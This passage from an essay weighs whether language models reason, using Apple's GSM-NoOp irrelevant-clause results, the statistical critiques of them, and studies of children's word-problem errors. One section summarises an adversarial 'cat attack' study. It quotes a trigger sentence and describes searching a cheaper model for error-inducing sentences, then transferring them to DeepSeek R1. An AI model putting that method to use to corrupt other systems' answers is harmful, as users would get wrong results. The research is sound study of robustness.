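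Other researchers have used distractors that no reader could sensibly use in the solution. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test in which a program generates each problem from a network of quantities. The program first fixes the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds others outside it. In one problem, the number of meat markets on an arts campus depends on the number of Zion Markets in a science park, which in turn depends on the number of T&T supermarkets on the arts campus. The problem also gives the number of T&T supermarkets on the engineering campus, which plays no part in the answer.

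Yang and colleagues tested six models: Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Llama. They used 100 problems for each combination of length and number of distractors. On problems that needed five steps, increasing the number of distractors from one to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Implied relevance doesn't explain this drop well, because the problems state plainly how each quantity depends on the others.

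The models' final answers held up better than these figures suggest, because step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every written step is right. Fifteen distractors also make a problem much longer and harder to follow than a single remark about small kiwis does. People might struggle with it too, but Yang and colleagues did not test any. They cited the flanker task, in which people respond to one symbol while ignoring those around it, and become slower and less accurate as distractors increase. That task tests rapid attention, so it is weak evidence of how people would handle a written math problem.

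*Cats confuse reasoning LLM* gives an even clearer case of irrelevance. It describes a search for sentences that cause errors when added to a math problem. The researchers searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tried the most effective sentences on stronger ones, including DeepSeek R1. Adding one of these sentences, "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives", more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

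According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, three such additions tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. That is an increase of 200%, although the article's subheading put it at 300%. One addition asked whether the answer might be around 175, which a reader could fairly take as a hint, so it wasn't irrelevant in Grice's sense. The remark about cats can't be explained that way, but R1 still solved more than 95% of the problems, and the researchers had deliberately searched for sentences that would cause errors.

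The researchers also wrote that a person would immediately disregard such text, but they tested no people. They are probably right about the cats, since few adults would try to use the sentence in a calculation. But it might still distract some of them into making a mistake, and an increase of three percentage points is so small that only an experiment could show whether it happens in people too.

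Other studies confirm that distractors still cause errors, though not equally in all models. *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran et al., 2025) found that irrelevant numbers caused an average relative drop in performance of about 26%. Further training on such problems improved performance by about 8%. Yang and colleagues found that training with many distractors made models more robust, as one would expect if the errors come partly from a habit learned on problems without distractors.

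*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that even random documents can sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered grade-school problems to resemble the messy questions that real users ask. This noise harmed open models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed models. Prompting the models to clean up the question before solving it improved results by 2% to 12%.

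Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be the most recent model with published results on clauses modeled on GSM-NoOp, and companies have since released stronger models. Its near-zero loss on the audited problems suggests that the newest models would also handle a single clearly irrelevant remark well. It is less certain how they would do on the clauses that GPT-5.5 removed.

### What the statistical critiques cover

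Two statistical critiques of Apple's paper mainly concern the changed names and numbers, though they are sometimes taken to undermine the whole paper. Ivanova and colleagues cast doubt on the drop in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic but confirmed the one on GSM-NoOp. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the comparison between original and altered problems on 20 open models and found a significant change in only eight. It also showed that GSM-Symbolic contains larger numbers than the original problems, which accounted for some of the remaining differences. It explicitly left out the irrelevant clauses.

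In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to Ivanova's group that someone who truly understands a question should get it right even when the names change. They conceded that people sometimes slip but said, without giving measurements, that they believed this variation was "extremely small" on grade-school problems.

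## Whether human errors undercut the claim that models do not reason

Apple's case against the models comes down to a short argument:

1. A solver that reasons would not lose much accuracy when someone adds an irrelevant clause to a problem.
2. Language models lose a lot of accuracy.
3. Therefore language models do not reason.

Critics reject the first premise, arguing that children also lose accuracy even though they can reason. If the critics are right, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Showing that models reason would take separate evidence.

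The critics have little evidence that humans fail in the same way. Muth's eighth graders were less accurate when problems included irrelevant information, but Hickendorff's 444 pupils were not, and neither study used clauses like those in GSM-NoOp.

Apple offered its conclusion as a hypothesis, so it is fairer to consider a weaker version of the argument, in which a model's failures on altered problems should lower our confidence that it can reason but do not prove that it cannot. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. They illustrate it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, which leads the tutor to suspect cheating or memorized answers.

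Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds that the solver reasons, after the test = odds before × P(large fall | reasons) / P(large fall | does not reason)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of solvers that don't reason would show a large drop in score. Seeing such a drop would then divide the odds that a model reasons by 18 if only 5% of reasoning solvers would show one, but by only 1.5 if 60% would. Data on people help to estimate that percentage for reasoning solvers, so the reply to Apple is stronger the further people's scores drop.

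### Whether people lose less

A defender of Apple can accept that people are sometimes misled but argue that their accuracy falls by far less than GPT-4o's 32 points. That would support the first premise, but nobody has the figures to show it, and the direct comparison by Nikolaiev and colleagues was too small to settle the question.

A fair comparison between people and models requires the same test conditions as well as the same problems. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The models Apple tested saw eight worked examples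 in which nearly every number mattered. For a fair comparison, people would need to see the same eight, which might well make them more likely to use irrelevant numbers, such as the count of small kiwis.

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* reports that 15-year-olds solved 41% of a selection of problems from the international PISA tests, while OpenAI's o3 solved all of them. These results show that o3 is better at those problems, but not whether an irrelevant clause would lower its accuracy more than the students'. Finding that out would require testing both with and without the clause.

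*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard in such comparisons: researchers excuse people's mistakes as slips but expect near-perfect scores from models. Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to this when they answered their statistical critics in a later appendix. They described an ideal reasoner facing a problem in which only the names have changed:

P(new version right | original right) = 1

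P(new version right | original wrong) = 0

They compared this reasoner to a student who knows all of grade-school math and no high-school math. On a test with 10 questions of each kind, that student scores 10 every time. Gemma2-9b, their example model, did not behave like this.

Real people don't quite behave like this either. The authors believed that people come very close, but they had no measurements to support this. Even if they are right, they were discussing changed names and calculation slips, so their belief can't replace a measurement of how people handle an added clause.

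### Whether people can correct themselves

In *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, Mitchell conjectures that people can overcome such errors by thinking carefully, which suggests another way to defend the premise. The test of reasoning would then be whether a solver corrects its errors when it deliberates.

An eye-tracking study offers some support for this in children. *The consistency effect depends on markedness* (van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues, 2009) compared 20 stronger and 20 weaker problem solvers aged 10 to 12. Some of the problems contained a word that suggested the wrong operation. For example, a bottle of wine costs 7 euros at one shop, 2 euros more than at another, and the child has to find the price of four bottles at the second shop. "More" suggests adding, but the second shop charges 5 euros a bottle, so the answer is 20 euros.

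When the misleading word was "more", the weaker solvers reread the important parts longer and more often than in straightforward problems, and their error rate was no higher. When it was "less", they did no extra rereading and made more errors. Rereading may have prevented errors, though the study doesn't prove it, and it tested misleading keywords rather than irrelevant clauses.

The closest equivalent in a language model is writing out its steps. Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, tested models on 500 pairs of problems with this kind of misleading wording. Asking for step-by-step solutions generally raised accuracy, but it also tended to widen the gap between the straightforward and misleading versions. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA2 70B Chat rose from 16.4% to 82.8% on the straightforward versions and from 14.8% to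 61.4% on the misleading ones. Some of that widening was to be expected, since a model that gets only 16% of the straightforward versions right has little room to do worse on the misleading ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap shrank from 9.4 points to 1.4.

Other attempts to make models correct themselves had limited success. Apple's worked examples barely helped most models, and in the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, telling models to ignore irrelevant information raised scores by about five points. Models trained to produce long chains of reasoning may do better. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem and then solve it when allowed a longer chain. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was built to work this way, had the best score on GSM-NoOp, but its score still fell by 17.5 points.

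These results suggest that the models of 2024 were poor at correcting themselves. To show that people do better, researchers would have to ask people who were misled by Apple's irrelevant clauses to check their work, then count how many corrected their answers.

### The same error from different causes

A child and a model may also give the same wrong answer for different reasons. The child might lose track of the question, while the model imitates a subtraction problem from its training data. If so, the child's mistake does not undercut the claim that the model isn't reasoning.

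Opedal and colleagues looked for three patterns that psychologists had found in children, using 23 combinations of model and prompt for each:

- Children do worse when the wording suggests the wrong operation. So did the models, significantly in 20 of the 23 tests.
- Children find it harder to compare two people's apples than to follow apples changing hands, even when the arithmetic is identical. The models showed this pattern in 21 tests.
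- Children find sums harder when they have to carry a digit. The models showed a significant effect in only one test.

The researchers thought training data was the most plausible explanation for the models' childlike weakness. In three public sets of word problems, they counted 15 straightforward comparison problems and three misleading ones, and far more problems about transferring objects than about comparing quantities. A model trained on such text could pick up the weakness without sharing its cause in children. They thought it possible but less likely that models and people understand and plan in similar ways. None of their tests used an irrelevant clause.

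The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) also attributes some errors to abilities that models lack and others to biases they share with people. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes an earlier study of GPT-3.5 in which many wrong answers did not follow the usual human biases, and some had correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. The newest commercial models no longer made errors from those biases on classic tests.

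A solver may have an ability even when it fails for a reason that humans would not. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a solver is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply it only to models' successes, doubting that a success shows competence but taking a failure as proof that there is none.

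One of their examples shows how a model could be competent at a task and still fail at it. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier kept interfering until further training removed them. A language model might likewise have a sound method for word problems and a habit of using every number, which sometimes overrides the method. This is only a possibility for GSM-NoOp, because the scores don't show which process produced an answer.

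The distinction is also a weaker defense of the models than it first appears. Millière and Rathkopf excuse a failure only when its cause is separate from the ability being tested. Spotting irrelevant facts is arguably separate from planning arithmetic, but it is a large part of understanding word problems, which is what Apple asked about. A model that regularly fails to spot them has a real weakness in that ability, even if it can do the arithmetic.

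Grzankowski and colleagues argue that predicting the next word is sometimes a reasoning task, in reply to people who think a system trained to do it can only imitate. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model could learn to draw the conclusion, or it could just remember the phrase. We can't tell from the training method which it does.

### Children who only combine numbers

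One can also answer the critics by accepting that children make the same error but denying that they are reasoning when they make it. Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that unsuccessful solvers pick out the numbers and keywords and turn them directly into a calculation. In the wine problem, such a solver sees "more", adds 7 and 2, and answers 36 euros. Successful solvers picture the situation first and plan from that. The researchers found support for this in two experiments. One tracked where undergraduates looked, and the other tested whether they remembered a problem's meaning or its exact wording.

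The first strategy closely resembles what Apple's researchers said the models do, which is convert statements into operations without understanding them. A child who subtracts five kiwis because "smaller" sounds like subtraction may not be reasoning about that problem either. If so, children's errors are not a counterexample to the first premise.

I think this is the best defense of Apple's argument, but it comes at a price.

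Everyone agrees that the same child reasons on other occasions. The weaker solvers in the study by van der Schoot and colleagues seemed to switch strategies depending on whether a problem used "more" or "less". Reasoning in this sense describes a single solution rather than a solver, which also fits Apple's definition of reasoning as a process. GSM-NoOp would then show at most that the models did not reason on the problems they missed, which is weaker than showing that they cannot reason. One of the models, o1-preview, solved 77.4% of the problems.

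Correct answers should be interpreted with the same caution. A solver who only follows keywords gets many ordinary problems right, so a high score on GSM8K is weak evidence of reasoning. A correct answer to a problem with a distractor is better evidence, because a solver who used every number would get it wrong.

A solver can also reason well about the wrong problem. *The role of understanding in solving word problems* reports that children's errors were often correct solutions to problems they had misunderstood. The three kinds of error that Apple printed fit this description. The answer of 185 kiwis is right if the small ones don't count, $261.90 is what Liam's supplies would have cost last year, and $39 is how much more the loaves left after the donation are worth than the muffins. In each case the model did the arithmetic correctly but answered a different question. This doesn't explain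 why the model misread the question. One possible reason is that it was imitating a familiar type of problem.

### The replies in 2025

In a 2025 Communications of the ACM article on Apple's later puzzle paper, Marcus addressed the objection that humans fail too. He conceded that many people also fail at the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. But he answered that people invented computers to do large, tedious tasks reliably, so a machine should do better. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, which doesn't excuse the models' failures.

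Marcus's article also quotes a private message to him from Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of both Apple papers, who wrote that the argument is "NOT" that people have no limits and models do. Mirzadeh argued that the models did no better even when the researchers gave them the algorithm and they only had to follow it. He concluded from the models' written thoughts that "their process is not logical and intelligent".

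This argument no longer needs the premise that reasoners don't make such errors, so human mistakes don't refute it. But it has other weaknesses. A person who knew the algorithm could easily slip while solving the puzzle with eight discs, which takes at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. The written thoughts are also uncertain evidence, because research by Subbarao Kambhampati, which Marcus praises in the same article, shows that what models write doesn't always match what they do. Mirzadeh was also defending the puzzle paper, and his message contains no new evidence about irrelevant clauses.

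### Reliability is a separate question

Marcus mostly complains that the models are unreliable, as he did in 2024. Reliability doesn't depend on whether a system reasons, since a pocket calculator is reliable without reasoning and a tired accountant makes mistakes despite reasoning.

Human errors do little to answer the complaint that irrelevant details make models unreliable. If a billing system overcharges one customer in five because of an irrelevant note, that is still a problem even if a clerk might have done the same. The comparison with people matters only when someone is choosing between the system and a clerk. They then need to know both error rates on the actual task and how likely someone is to catch each kind of error. GSM-NoOp scores from 2024 don't provide those figures for a current model.

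### What recent proofs show

The general claim that language models cannot reason is no longer tenable under Apple's definition of reasoning, which requires logical steps toward a novel goal. Models have now produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems. In November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a proof of the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

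A single success can mislead when the solver might have memorized the answer, but there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorize. Levent Alpöge guided the approach, so the model didn't produce the proof alone. But by his own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude far outpaced him near the end. If pattern matching can produce a new proof of this difficulty, calling the process pattern matching no longer distinguishes it from reasoning.

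The proof is much weaker evidence about reliability, because a model that can produce a great proof can still sometimes misread a word problem about shopping. A mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes the checker, whereas every wrong answer on GSM-NoOp lowers the model's score.

Evidence from newer models doesn't settle what the models of 2024 were doing, because companies have since changed both the models and their training. An ability that appeared by 2026 may have been missing or much weaker two years earlier. The 2026 replication is more direct evidence, because it tested GPT-4o itself and found almost no loss of accuracy on the clauses that passed its audit, but it too measured only answers. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside a model to find out what causes its errors, and researchers could still do that with Llama3-8B and Phi-3,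 whose weights are public.
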